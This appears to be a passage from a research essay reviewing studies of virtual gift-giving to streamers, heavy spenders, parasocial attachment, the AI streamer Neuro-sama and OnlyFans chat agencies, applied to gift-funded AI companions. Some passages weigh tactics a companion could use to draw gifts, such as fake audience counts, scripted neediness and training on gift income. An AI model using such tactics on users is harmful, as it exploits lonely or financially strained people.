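A whale, or very heavy spender, could be a wealthy person with an expensive hobby or someone spending their rent money. Performers and platforms earn the same from both. The two can't be told apart from the payment records, which contain amounts and usernames but not incomes.

Individual cases show that some people spend money they can't easily replace. MustShareNews' *Woman in China spends nearly S$369K on tips for live streamers* describes a 23-year-old who gave nearly 2 million yuan to an online girl group in six months, and as much as 100,000 yuan in a day. She started with a tip of 100 yuan and later used her inheritance from her late father, without her family's consent, to help a favourite win a battle. But newspapers pick such cases because they are shocking, and have little reason to report on rich people who spend the same amount comfortably. According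 to Market Realist, TikTok's spending badges go up to a level that takes $848,000 in tips, which suggests that the company expects some very large givers.

Researchers know more about heavy spenders in video games, which also rely on a few large payers. In *Heavy spenders in digital games*, Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,308 Austrian students aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money inside a game in the past year. The top tenth of those spenders supplied 61.4% of the money. Spending may be even more concentrated across mobile games as a whole, as the paper cites an estimate that 5.5% of players generated more than 67% of the sector's revenue in 2018.

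Meschik and colleagues also report a Gini index of 0.854, which is probably not comparable with the similar figure for the largest VTubers. Given the top tenth's share and the number of students in each spending bracket, the index among payers alone could not be much above 0.8. An index of 0.854 would make sense if it also included students who played but bought nothing.

The heavy spenders did not come from richer homes than the other spenders. They averaged 9.58 on a 13-point scale of family affluence, based on things like cars and holidays, while the others averaged 9.71. The heavy spenders had spent an average of €1,005 in the year, while the median spender had about €50 a month to spend in total. This is fairly good evidence that, at least among teenagers, heavy spenders are not simply the people with the most money. It doesn't show that they were in financial trouble, since they may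 have had more money of their own despite their families' similar affluence.

Heavy spenders were also more likely to score above the cut-off for probable gaming disorder (14.1%, compared with 4.2% of the other spenders). Students with probable gaming disorder supplied 10.3% of all the money, and students with probable gambling disorder supplied 14.7%, so at least three quarters came from students in neither group. Meschik and colleagues treat the gambling result as exploratory because only the 103 spenders who had recently gambled answered those questions.

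The link between spending and problem gambling depends heavily on what people buy. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers about loot boxes, which are paid random draws like the card draws on some companion apps. Problem gambling severity accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in spending on loot boxes, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. A virtual rose with a fixed price is more like those other items, which suggests that a companion app would get more of its income from problem gamblers if it sold card draws than if it sold gifts. Gift battles may fall in between, because the giver knows what the gift is but not whether it will win.

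Heavy spending does not always go with unhappiness either. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (2022) compared players who bought loot boxes with players who did not. The buyers scored about twice as high for gambling problems (2.20 against 1.07) but almost the same for wellbeing (46.09 against 45.81). *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* (2025) reanalysed earlier surveys, measuring spending relative to disposable income instead of in currency. On that measure, people who spent more were more distressed.

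If the same is true of gifts, a company cannot tell from the size of users' payments which of them it is hurting. A person who gives $100 a month out of $150 in spare income may be in more difficulty than one who gives $2,000. Live-streaming platforms have little information about what their users can afford, but a companion AI could have much more, because people tell it about their overdue bills and lost jobs.

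None of this evidence shows how lonely gift senders are or how many regret their gifts. The game surveys did not cover giving to a person or character, and people may have quite different reasons for buying a sword for themselves than for buying a rose for a favourite performer.

### Surveys of attachment and giving

Many researchers have asked whether people give because they feel close to the performer. They usually use a structural-equation model. They measure each attitude with several questions, draw arrows between the attitudes to represent a theory, and estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations between people's answers.

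Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The role of para-social relationship in live streaming virtual gift purchase*, applied this method to 433 survey responses. The data supported a model in which a parasocial relationship leads viewers to become absorbed in the stream, and absorption leads them to buy gifts. An online survey by Lin, a media researcher in Taiwan, found that enjoyment, loyalty and trust were all associated with a stronger intention to give. The effects of the parasocial bond also varied with how strongly viewers sensed the presence of other people. However, viewers who say they would like to give may never do so.

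Zhang found a much looser connection on DouYu. Of 267 viewers who answered the questionnaire, 201 had never given anything, although most described some kind of closeness to a streamer. Zhang judged the link between parasocial relationships and gifts to be weak to moderate, based on how often givers chose particular descriptions of the streamer, which is a rougher measure than a correlation between two scales. Admiration for the streamer's gaming skill was at least as common a theme as friendship.

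One of the ten viewers Zhang interviewed said that a favourite streamer felt like a brother, but that "my closeness to the streamer does not drive me to give gifts". He watched more instead, and five other interviewees said much the same. If companion users behave like these viewers, a company that made its companion more lovable might get longer conversations and a larger inference bill, with little extra gift income. However, nearly 90% of Zhang's respondents had monthly incomes below RMB3,000, and people with more money might have given gifts out of the same affection.

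### Why these surveys cannot show that attachment causes spending

Each person answered these surveys only once, so the results cannot show whether attachment or giving came first. Someone who has spent $200 on a streamer may conclude that the streamer matters to them. The streamer may also start greeting that person by name, which would deepen the bond. A third factor, such as having long, empty evenings, could produce both attachment and giving. People who tend to tick "strongly agree" will also do so for questions about both closeness and giving, which creates a correlation between their answers even if the two are unrelated.

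A structural-equation model does not remove the problem, because the researcher assumes which variable causes which. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between attachment and absorption, and 0.5 between absorption and giving. If attachment causes absorption and absorption causes giving, the correlation between attachment and giving should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It should also be 0.30 if giving causes absorption and absorption causes attachment, or if absorption causes both of the others, so a survey that finds 0.30 fits all three theories equally well.

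The theories suggest different companion designs for a company that wants gifts. If attachment causes giving, the company should make the character easier to love. If users instead become attached because they give, it should get each user to make a small first purchase as early as possible, perhaps a gift that costs a few cents.

Researchers can separate these explanations by following the same people for months or by varying one thing at random. In *Diamonds are a TikTokers’ best friend*, Archer, Broadbridge and Dyussembayeva combined twelve UK interviews with online experiments and found that people were more willing to give when the streamer acknowledged them. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a one-off survey, although it concerns willingness to give rather than actual payments.

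### The reasons givers offer

For *Motivations and Expectations for Virtual Gift-Giving in Douyin Live Streams*, Qiu and Klug (2021) interviewed twelve women aged 18 to 37 who sent gifts to young male hosts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some streams had hosts known for their looks. In others, the hosts stayed off camera and only chatted, sang or read aloud over a still picture, which is close to what a companion app with a voice feature provides. A third kind, the "friend-making hall", had several hosts at once, and viewers who gave enough could get a personal phone call or a private contact.

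Most of the women said they gave to show appreciation and support, and to make the host happy. One sent gifts worth up to 588 yuan, about $90, to cheer up a host who seemed exhausted, and others gave to help a host reach a target the platform had set. One woman held back when a host had already received enough from other people, even if she had enjoyed the performance. These accounts suggest that some people give in response to need. An artificial character has no such needs, but its maker can write in a bad day or a target it is about to miss.

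The women said they expected nothing in return, and most felt they were the host's equal. But in the gift battles Qiu and Klug observed, viewers clearly gave expecting a win. The women usually sent frequent small gifts rather than occasional large ones, but the small gifts added up, and the women put gifts ahead of other leisure purchases. Twelve volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, and people may prefer to describe themselves as generous rather than as hoping for attention.

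TikTok commissioned a larger survey from the polling company Ipsos, published in *Entertainment Redefined*. Ipsos questioned 500 Americans aged 18 to 49 in June and July 2025, including 300 TikTok users. Of those users, 68% had tried sending gifts on TikTok and 50% said they were likely to do so in the next month. These shares are many times higher than the 5% of DouYu's users who pay or the 8% of VTuber chatters who sent a Super Chat. However, Ipsos included only people who already knew about gifts, which leaves out many of those least likely to give. People are also much more likely to have tried sending a gift once than to pay in a particular quarter. We can therefore learn little from the survey about how many TikTok users give regularly.

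Tubefilter's *On TikTok Live, viewers are buying enough virtual gifts* (2025) lists the reasons people chose for giving. Showing appreciation for the creator's content came first at 35%. Making the stream more interactive and being noticed among the viewers each got 34%, engaging with the content or other viewers got 32%, and celebrating a milestone got 31%. TikTok and Ipsos emphasise appreciation, but with at most 300 people answering, the four-point gap between the first and last reasons could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that givers have several motives, none clearly more common than the others.

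### Why surveys and payment records disagree

The surveys describe a broad group of people who give modest amounts, largely to say thank you, while the payment records show that most of the income comes from a few people. Both can be accurate because a survey counts every giver equally, whereas people who give more account for a larger share of a company's income.

Suppose Ipsos had surveyed 200 givers, of whom 20 were whales who supplied 85% of the money. If 72 of the 180 smaller givers chose appreciation as their motive and none of the whales did, 36% of givers would have chosen it, but they would account for only 6% of the income. If all 20 whales and nobody else had another motive, such as fear of losing the performer's affection, it would appear in just 10% of the answers but account for 85% of the income. A company that adjusted its companion to raise gift income would end up serving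 the second motive, even if appreciation was the more common answer in its published survey.

Asking more people the same questions would not help much unless researchers also knew what each person had spent. People who give very large amounts are rare, and few people in the existing samples have spent even moderate sums. Of the 267 people in Zhang's survey, 33 had given only free gifts, 24 had spent no more than RMB100, and at most nine had spent more than about $15 in total. The sixth-highest spender in the Australian investigation spent over ten thousand times that amount in a month.

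## What performers do that brings in gifts: experiments and stream data

Suppose a singer smiles more on evenings when she receives more gifts. Her smile may persuade people to give, the gifts may make her smile, or a good song may cause both. Live streams give researchers better ways than surveys to tell these explanations apart. The platform logs every gift, the video shows what the performer was doing, and platforms sometimes let researchers change one thing at random. Most of these studies measure actual payments, and several also measure viewers' unpaid activity.

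### An experiment with fake viewers

In August 2016, a Chinese streaming app agreed to inflate the audience count on some of its streams. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Do Larger Audiences Generate Greater Revenues Under Pay What You Want?*, randomly divided 165 streamers into three groups, and 153 of them went on air during the month-long experiment. One group streamed as usual. Starting after the tenth minute of each stream, the app added an average of two fake viewers a minute in one of the other groups and four in the other. These were dormant accounts that only raised the viewer count on the screen.

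Fake viewers were assigned to streamers at random, so differences in talent should not explain the results. Streamers in the ordinary group received an average of 0.50 yuan a minute in gifts, compared with 1.04 yuan for those with the slower inflow of fake viewers and 0.91 yuan for those with the faster inflow. The difference between the two inflow groups could easily be due to chance. From the minute-by-minute changes, Lu and colleagues estimated that each extra displayed viewer added about 0.01 yuan a minute, or 1% of the average. This benefit shrank as the displayed count rose and turned negative above 567 viewers.

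Some of the money came from new arrivals, as about one real viewer joined for every 50 fake ones. But the average gift per real viewer also rose, by about a fifth for every 100 viewers added to the displayed count. Lu and colleagues attribute this to status, because a gift impresses more people in a bigger crowd. If viewers had mainly been paying for the streamer's attention, gifts per person should have fallen, since a bigger crowd makes that attention harder to get. However, the streamers saw the inflated count too, so gifts may have risen because streamers put on a better show when they thought 150 people were watching instead of ten.

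Lu and colleagues also used speech recognition to count how often streamers said "welcome", "hello", "thank you" and "many thanks". Streamers said these about six times a minute in total. A larger displayed audience raised gifts more when the streamer used these words often. They call this result exploratory because the streamers chose their own words. The whole audience could also hear the thanks, and a giver may value private thanks less.

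### When other viewers give more

Three of the same researchers later ran an experiment with fake gifts, reported in *Crowding-Out in Content Monetization Under Pay What You Want* (2025). Fake viewers joined every stream but sent gifts in only some of them, in random amounts at random times. Real viewers who saw these gifts gave less, chatted less and left sooner. The change came mainly from people who had given heavily before the experiment. Likes, which appear without the viewer's name, were unaffected.

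The likely explanation is that heavy givers were competing for status and withdrew when it became more expensive. A viewer interviewed for *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* similarly said that a gift of 50 yuan made no sense after someone else had sent 1,000.

The streamers' faces became happier when the fake gifts arrived. Roddel (2023), in *‘Crowding out’ the competition*, quotes Shijie Lu, one of the researchers, as saying that such expressions "would induce more tips from the audience". Viewers in this experiment still gave less overall, so any extra tips the expressions brought in did not make up for the loss. The findings suggest that platforms could earn more by splitting a crowded stream into smaller virtual sessions with fewer heavy givers in each. A private companion goes further, because each user is alone with the character and no richer fan can discourage a heavy giver.

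Other studies have found that gifts encourage more gifts. 廖, 王 and colleagues (2021), in *网红直播打赏收入影响因素的实证研究*, studied 41 video game streamers from five agencies and found that ordinary viewers gave more when the top givers did. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the role of influencers on live streaming platforms*, found that viewers gave more often after an influencer joined a stream, especially when many viewers were linked to one another.

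Zhou and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. If gifts rose from 10 to 15 an hour in streams that an influencer joined, and from 10 to 12 in similar streams without one, the estimated effect would be three gifts an hour. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the influencer. That assumption would fail if influencers joined streams that were already quickly becoming popular.

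Both patterns may be real but occur in different audiences. 曾 and 费 (2023), in *直播经济中的准社会交往机制*, analysed DouYu streams with a threshold regression, which looks for a cut-off at which the relationship between two things changes. In what they call "competitive" audiences, higher spending by the top givers led others to give less and held back the streamer's income, while in "following" audiences it led others to give more and raised that income.

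曾 and 费 also found that streamers earned more when they had more "commodified intimacy" with their viewers, closeness that has become part of what is for sale. This closeness wasn't randomly assigned, so generous viewers may have made the streamers warmer. Sharing personal information went with higher income in competitive audiences but lower income in following ones. 曾 and 费 suggest that in following audiences, sharing took away the top givers' advantage of knowing more about the streamer than other viewers did. A companion could share its "secrets" only with big givers, but users who can't see each other's chats would have to trust the company's claim that the secrets were exclusive.

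### Happy and sad performers

In *Happiness Begets Money*, Lin, Yao and Chen (2021) examined 1,450 streams minute by minute. They could not assign moods at random, so they used a panel vector autoregression, which predicts each measure from the recent values of all the measures. If a streamer's smile at 9:05 helps predict gifts at 9:06, after accounting for the gifts at 9:05, the smile may have helped bring in the later gifts. The same model can test whether gifts at 9:05 predict smiles at 9:06.

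Lin and colleagues found that streamers' and viewers' behavior affected each other. Happier streamers had happier and more active audiences, who gave more gifts in particular, and streamers smiled more when viewers were more active. These effects appeared only after a stream had been running for a while, and only for streamers who were more experienced, more popular or better paid in the past. A cheerful manner may therefore do little to bring in gifts from a user who has only just met a companion AI. Even when a smile comes before a gift, something else may have caused both. For example, a singer may smile as she reaches the last verse of a song that the audience was already about to reward.

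In *The impact of streamer emotions on viewer gifting behavior*, Xi, Xu and colleagues (2023) matched 1,810 hours of video with 358,002 gift records and found that viewers gave more when streamers looked happy or surprised. Some negative expressions, such as sadness, could also increase gifts. Greater viewer loyalty strengthened the positive effects of emotion and weakened the negative ones. A sad face may make viewers want to help, which would fit the woman in Qiu and Klug's interviews who sent gifts to cheer up an exhausted host. But streamers may also have looked sad because they were singing a sad song that viewers liked.

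Viewers seem to respond differently to virtual idols than to ordinary streamers. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Synchronicity of Emotion Between Steamers and Viewers Influence Consumption?*, compared the two groups. Virtual idols, like VTubers, are human performers who appear as animated characters. The study divided the streams into 5,952 intervals of 20 seconds, used software to score the emotion in the performer's voice in each, and measured what viewers spent in the next. The table converts the study's estimates into the approximate change in spending when an emotion rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

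| Emotion in the voice | Human streamer | Virtual idol |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +2% | +4% |
| Sadness | +4% | +1% |

On these figures, sadness earned human streamers more than happiness did, but it earned virtual idols almost nothing. Duan and colleagues suggest that viewers see an animated character's sadness as superficial because the character has no real life. If so, an AI companion that talks about its bad day might have even more trouble, since there is no person behind its voice.

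Duan and colleagues predicted that human streamers' happiness would have the stronger effect on viewers' emotions but found the opposite, so the happiness result needs to be replicated. They attribute the spending differences to how closely viewers' emotions matched the performer's, but their measure of viewers' emotions looks doubtful. Viewers' messages scored, on average, between 0.51 and 0.57 for all six emotions, from happiness to fear, which suggests that the software could barely tell them apart. The figures in the table don't rely on that measure.

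Emotion has a different effect when viewers are shopping for themselves. The American Marketing Association's *Livestream Retailers Why Hosts Should Sell with a Poker Face* describes a study of about 100,000 sales pitches in which hosts' displays of emotion hurt sales. QUT (2026), an Australian university, reports on 1,308 selling streams in which hosts who often switched between emotions got more likes and comments at first but sold less. An app that sells outfits or pictures for the user's own enjoyment might therefore benefit from a calmer character than one that sells gifts, although a product pitch is very different from a conversation with a companion.

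### Free gifts and gifts in return

Rewarding viewers for their time can also increase what they spend. In late 2019 a video game streaming platform in Asia began giving viewers coins for their time on the platform, and viewers could exchange the coins for free "stickers" to send to streamers. The average number of free stickers a viewer sent a given streamer rose from 30–40 a week to more than 800. Ghose, Mayya and Yu (2023), in *Do Non-monetary Virtual Gifts Enhance or Diminish Voluntary Paid Gifts?*, estimated that paid gifts also rose, by 15.95%, though free gifts could have replaced them. They compare the stickers to free samples that get people into the habit of giving.

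The direction of this effect is better established than its size. In a later version of the study, Yu, Mayya and Ghose report several models, one of which implies a rise of about 58%. They found no effect when they pretended that the policy had started up to six weeks earlier, which makes it less likely that spending was already rising. But they counted viewers as affected once they sent a streamer more free gifts, which was partly the viewers' own choice. Someone who had just become fond of a streamer would probably send her more free gifts and more paid ones.

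Most of the extra money came from people who already spent a lot. The top quarter of spenders gave each streamer about 4,283 more a week in local currency, compared with 189 for the rest. A companion app could give users a free rose to send each day and have the character react warmly, as a sample of what a paid gift would bring. But Ghose and colleagues found that viewers sent more expensive paid gifts after other viewers had sent free ones, apparently to get attention, so part of the effect might be missing in a private chat.

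A companion could also give something to the user first. On Twitch, a streaming platform used largely for video games, viewers can buy channel subscriptions for other people in the chat, often for recipients picked at random. *The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* (2025) uses this as a natural experiment, since the researchers did not have to arrange the random assignment themselves. People who received a gift were more likely to give one, according to University of Michigan's *Who pays it forward?*. The effect depended on the type of gift, and anonymous gifts typically did not lead to more giving. Recipients gave to other viewers in public, so the result is only weak evidence that a user would repay a character privately.

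### How gifts change the performer

A streamer who earns gifts by smiling may learn to smile more. Those gifts are the closest human counterpart to a training signal. In the fake-gift experiment, gifts sent at random immediately made streamers look clearly happier. But a person can be pleased to receive money without performing differently the next day.

The evidence on later behaviour mostly concerns how often people stream and whether they quit. Among 46,457 people who streamed on one large Chinese platform between November 2016 and June 2017, those who received more gifts started their next stream sooner, but the effect was tiny. Doubling a day's gifts shortened the wait by about 0.6%, or less than 20 minutes for someone who streams every other day. Doubling the number of chat messages shortened it by about 1.7%, so streamers responded to attention at least as much as to money.

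The fake-viewer experiment supports the same conclusion. Gift income per minute roughly doubled, yet the streamers did not stream significantly more often or for longer. Lu and colleagues suggest that most of them streamed as a hobby or a part-time job and had fixed schedules. The extra money was also modest, at roughly 20 to 30 yuan for a typical 50-minute stream before the platform took its share. This is a reason for caution about the finding by 廖 and colleagues that streamers who stay on air longer earn more. Longer streams may bring in more gifts, or streamers may stay on because the gifts keep coming.

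Gifts had a clearer connection with quitting. On the large platform, streamers who received more gifts and messages were less likely to leave, and the connection was stronger for experienced streamers. About 65% of all the streamers had stopped by the final month. If a platform starts with equal numbers of cheerful and reserved newcomers, and half of the cheerful ones quit but three quarters of the reserved ones do, two thirds of the remaining streamers will be cheerful, even though nobody has changed. A company makes a similar selection when it tests several versions of a companion and keeps the one that earns the most.

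Gifts could affect an AI model's behavior far more than they affected these streamers' behavior. Streamers have other jobs, get tired and may dislike acting in certain ways for money. A company that trains a model on gift income decides how much weight to give each gift and how long to train.

### What a private companion could copy

Some reasons for giving require other viewers, while others could work between one user and one character.

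| Reason for giving | Needs other viewers? | What a private companion could do |
|---|---|---|
| Status and rankings | Yes | Little, unless the app adds a leaderboard or an audience count |
| Rivalry with other givers | Yes | Little, unless the app shows what others give |
| Thanks | No | Thank the user by name and mention the gift again later |
| Visible happiness | No | Be cheerful, and more so after a gift |
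| Reciprocity | No | Give the user small presents or favours first |
| Apparent need | No | Talk about troubles of its own |

The best causal evidence is for reasons to give that users lack when they talk to a companion in private, such as status. Researchers randomly varied the size of the audience and the gifts that viewers saw, but not how grateful, happy or sad streamers were. An app could try to restore status as a reason to give by saying that 212 people are talking to the same character, and the fake-viewer experiment suggests that such a number can raise spending even if it is false. But viewers in that experiment could be seen giving, while a companion's user would know that nobody was watching.

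Even for motives that don't need an audience, the evidence comes from studies of public streams. A viewer who gives to a smiling streamer may want to please her, be seen pleasing her, or both. A platform could separate these motives by randomly hiding some gifts from other viewers while still showing them to the streamer. The amount people gave when they knew their gifts were hidden would be a better guide than public gifts to what a private companion could earn.

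Gratitude and cheerfulness are probably the safest traits for a gift-funded companion to copy. Qiu and Klug cite earlier research in which streamers who showed appreciation often received further gifts, and the results for happiness hold for both human and drawn faces. Apparent need is less likely to work because viewers gave so little in response to a virtual idol's sadness, although a user who has talked to the same companion for a year might react differently. The stream experiments did not test jealousy, flattery or begging, so they can't show whether those traits would bring in more gifts than good humour.

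## Two working cases: an AI streamer paid by its viewers, and paid private chat

The experiments on gifts involved human performers and public audiences, while a companion app offers an artificial character in a private chat. Two existing businesses each share one of these features with companion apps. Viewers of Neuro-sama, an AI streamer, knowingly pay an artificial character, but in public. Subscribers to sites such as OnlyFans pay for private messages from a particular person, although someone else may be writing them.

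### How a paid message reaches Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama looks like a VTuber, but a language model produces its speech. Vedal, a pseudonymous British programmer, built the first version in 2018 to play a rhythm game. He relaunched it in December 2022 with a voice, an anime-style avatar and the ability to answer viewers. It now streams on his Twitch channel and on Bilibili, a Chinese platform.

Twitch viewers can subscribe to the channel for about $5 a month, or buy subscriptions for other viewers. They can also attach Bits, Twitch's in-app currency, to a chat message, which then stands out. The streamer receives one cent per Bit.

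A paid message appears on the stream, and the language model writes a reply. A filter replaces prohibited statements with the word "filtered", and speech software reads the result aloud while captions appear on screen. Vedal has declined to explain how the speech model works, so outsiders can't tell how the system chooses among messages or whether a larger payment moves a message up the queue.

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exchange. Neuro-sama was talking about its ability to remember when a viewer paid 500 Bits, worth $5 to the channel, to ask what it remembered about them. Neuro-sama then began a new segment in which it asked for viewers' birthdays and "remembered" them.

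Paying did not always get an answer from the model. According to an undated version of the channel's Twitch page, Neuro-sama could not currently read donation alerts. The page still included a request for viewers to "help me afford the processing power required", so inference costs, which a companion company would normally try to keep down, had become a reason to donate.

### Paying to be heard in a crowded chat

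Ye and colleagues compared eight of Neuro-sama's ordinary conversational streams with fourteen by Filian and Camila, two human VTubers with a similar playful style, leaving out special events. The hourly rates below come from their totals.

| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of streaming | 20.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Chat messages per hour | 26,700 | 14,100 | 8,600 |
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 | 12 |
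| Paid messages per 1,000 chat messages | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Neuro-sama received more than three times as many paid messages per hour as either human streamer, but much of the difference came from its busier chat. Per chat message, it received barely more paid messages than Camila, one of the two humans. Of the people who wrote in Neuro-sama's chat, 1.59% paid for at least one message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the two humans. With only three performers, this is weak evidence that being an AI makes a streamer better at attracting payment.

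The volume of chat explains why anyone would pay to talk to a machine. About 445 messages arrived every minute, and Neuro-sama has one voice, so it could not answer most of them aloud. Paid messages arrived about once every 90 seconds. Unlike the attention of a companion in a private chat, Neuro-sama's attention is scarce because many viewers compete for it, as they do for a human streamer's.

The clearest difference was that 85% of paid messages on Neuro-sama's streams tried to steer the stream, for example with a question or command, while more than half of those on human VTubers' streams only reacted to it, for example with praise or encouragement. Ye and colleagues used an AI model to classify each message based on the minute of video around it. One researcher checked 50 of the classifications and agreed with them all.

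From this, Ye and colleagues conclude that fans pay for a part in making the show. This is reasonable, but a message's content doesn't show why someone paid for it. The viewer who asked what Neuro-sama remembered about them changed the course of the stream, but may only have wanted personal attention. Questions and commands were also the largest category in Neuro-sama's unpaid chat, at 26%, so people may just address an AI differently from a human streamer. Viewers who encourage a human streamer can expect thanks, while asking a question is the obvious way to get an interesting reply from a language model.

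### Affection for the character, and for its developer

When asked directly, fans mostly gave other reasons. Ye and colleagues surveyed 334 people who watched Neuro-sama, and 42% had paid for something connected with it. Of those who had paid, 81% said they wanted to express affection for the character and 77% said they wanted to support Vedal and his work.

The questionnaire also listed influencing the stream as a motive, and asked people to pick only their one or two most important. If everyone kept to that limit, the percentages for all motives could add up to at most 200. The two leading motives accounted for 158, leaving at most 42 for the rest, so most payers did not count influence among their main reasons. However, the survey covered every kind of payment, while the logs covered only paid messages, and a fan could subscribe out of affection and still buy a message to change the subject.

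The same figures make it hard to say that people are paying for the AI alone. At least 58% of payers must have chosen both the character and Vedal, and at most 23% left Vedal out. He often appears on the streams as a small turtle on Neuro-sama's head, and in some broadcasts he fixes the AI's code while viewers suggest changes. Fans can watch his project improve and feel that their money helps. Users of commercial companions rarely have a developer like that to support.

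The survey also recruited largely through fan groups and offered plush toys as prizes, which attracted keen fans. More than half of the respondents watched almost every day, but only 42% had ever paid. Since 77% watched at least three times a week, at least 35% of the sample were frequent viewers who had never paid. As with the DouYu viewers who loved a streamer and simply watched more, strong attachment led to a lot of viewing but often no income.

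### Consistency and mischief

Many fans think of Neuro-sama in personal terms even though they know it is artificial. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 72% called it a technical project, 70% a virtual friend, and 69% an "electronic daughter" that needs care. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, the channel presents the character as a 14-year-old girl. This may encourage fans to feel protective.

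Ye and colleagues argue that these fans judge authenticity by consistency rather than by resemblance to a human. A human VTuber can slip out of character, quit or get caught in a scandal, but Neuro-sama has no performer whose private life could contradict the role. One fan described this as role-play that "never breaks character". In the survey, 83% of respondents saw a coherent and distinctive personality in its behavior.

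The case for consistency over human likeness rests mainly on interviews with 12 dedicated fans, whom the researchers asked specifically about the lack of a human performer. Nobody has tested how fans would react to a less consistent Neuro-sama. Fans also welcome some changes, and one long-time viewer spoke approvingly of upgrades to its intelligence, personality and voice. If consistency does matter more to fans than human likeness, a companion company that relied on attachment would have a reason to keep its character stable and to present any changes as growth. It might hesitate to make the character suddenly needier, even if a short test showed that doing so increased gifts.

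In the same survey, 92% said that fun interaction between the community and the AI was important in drawing them in, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. Much of the comedy is at Vedal's expense. According to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026), one fan said that Vedal's job was to make Neuro-sama "better at trolling him nonstop", and that he had to take away a metal-pipe sound effect because Neuro-sama kept using it.

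So the best-known AI to earn money from an audience is cheeky rather than needy or flattering. That is encouraging, but the humor depends on a crowd watching the AI insult its programmer. A lonely person talking privately to a companion might not enjoy being the target. Unpredictability causes problems in public too. Twitch banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023, and many observers blamed offensive remarks by Neuro-sama, including Holocaust denial. Vedal had already begun to strengthen Neuro-sama's filters.

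Vedal also runs a twin character, Evil Neuro. Many viewers felt sorry for it because they thought its birthday stream had received less effort than Neuro-sama's, and one fan told Ye and colleagues that the controversy had made them a committed member of the community. This suggests that sympathy for an artificial character's apparent misfortune can win loyalty. It doesn't contradict the stream data, in which animated performers' sadness brought in almost no extra spending, because the fan described loyalty and did not mention paying.

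*Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (2025), which analysed 108,000 Reddit posts and 136,000 YouTube comments about Neuro-sama, lists continuous operation among the advantages of AI performers. But in 2023 Vedal said he had cut streams from nine hours to two or three, partly to avoid boring or overwhelming viewers. A developer who wanted as many hours of viewing as possible would probably have made the streams longer.

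### Record income, with human help

Neuro-sama's largest known takings came during Hype Trains, a Twitch feature that starts when a channel receives many payments in a short time. A meter climbs through numbered levels as long as viewers keep paying. A Hype Train is rather like a gift battle without an opponent, since everyone can see the target and the time left.

| Hype Train | Level reached | Subscriptions | Bits |
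|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 |
| December 23, 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 |
| January 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 |

The first of these lasted about three hours. Tubefilter (2025) estimated that it earned the channel nearly $212,000 from subscriptions and $12,000 from Bits, assuming Twitch kept half of the subscription money. By comparison, the median human VTuber took in $127 a month from Super Chats.

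Bits supplied only about 5% of that income, so the paid messages that Ye and colleagues analysed were a small part of the money on the channel's biggest nights. A theory of why people buy messages may not explain why they buy subscriptions.

The 2025 Hype Train took place during a "subathon", a marathon stream that gets longer as viewers pay. Each new subscription added 11 seconds, according to Mein-MMO, so 84,904 of them would have added about 259 hours. The event's rules tied together payment and viewing time, which usually have to be measured separately. A companion app could similarly sell extra minutes of conversation, though each buyer would be paying only for their own.

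People did much of the asking for money. At the 2025 event, Neuro-sama's illustrator urged viewers on, and a promotion for the video game Valorant supplied more than 18,000 of the subscriptions by matching some of the ones viewers bought for others. Vedal was absent for the January 2026 record, but Camila, one of the human VTubers in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, encouraged viewers to give and promised to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama. These sums therefore show how much a community will pay at an event built around an AI character, not how much the character could raise alone.

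The January 2026 event made Neuro-sama's channel the most subscribed on Twitch. According to Tubefilter, it had more than 160,000 active subscriptions, compared with about 74,000 for the human streamer Jynxzi. Subscriptions later peaked at 343,215. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, relayed an outside estimate of at least $400,000 a month, made when the channel had about 165,000 subscribers. That matches half of a $5 subscription from each subscriber, before tax and running costs.

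Multiplying that figure by twelve would be a mistake because gifted subscriptions usually last a month. Jynxzi was back in first place before the Super Bowl in February, according to Tubefilter's *the nfl gets kind with creators before the super bowl*. Neuro-sama's channel has kept its audience, though, with just over a million followers on Twitch and 1.13 million on Bilibili by late 2026. Neuro-sama was due to perform at a concert in Hollywood on December 19.

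Ye and colleagues describe this kind of income as unusually stable. They used a Gini index, where lower means more even, to measure how income from paid messages was spread across each performer's streams. It was 0.24 for Neuro-sama, and 0.35 and 0.41 for the two human performers. But their sample left out special events, and 68% of the payers they surveyed said they paid mainly on special occasions, so the index shows only how even income was across ordinary streams. It also measures inequality between streams rather than between payers, so it can't show whether Neuro-sama relies on a few big spenders.

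### Private chat written to sell

OnlyFans is a subscription site known mainly for sexual content. Subscribers pay a creator a monthly fee, and can then send tips or buy locked pictures and videos that arrive in private messages. Popular creators can't personally answer thousands of subscribers, so some hire agencies whose staff, known as chatters, log in to the account and write as the creator.

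Chatters sell as well as talk, and many earn a commission on what they sell. A typical script moves from small talk to flirtation and then to a paid offer, followed by a more expensive one if the subscriber buys. Agencies keep notes on subscribers, especially big spenders, so that the next chatter on shift can ask about a man's new job as if from memory.

Commission gives chatters a reason to favor conversations that lead to sales. Suppose a chatter earns 5% of sales. One subscriber will probably buy a $200 video after twenty minutes of flirting, which would earn her $10. Another wants to spend an hour talking about his divorce and will buy nothing. A kind chatter may still listen to him, but she would earn less. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which paying people for measurable tasks draws their effort away from other tasks.

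The notes record what a subscriber responds to and what he has spent, and the agency uses them to decide what to offer him next. This matters even if the remembered details are accurate, the affection is sincere, and the chatter enjoys the conversation.

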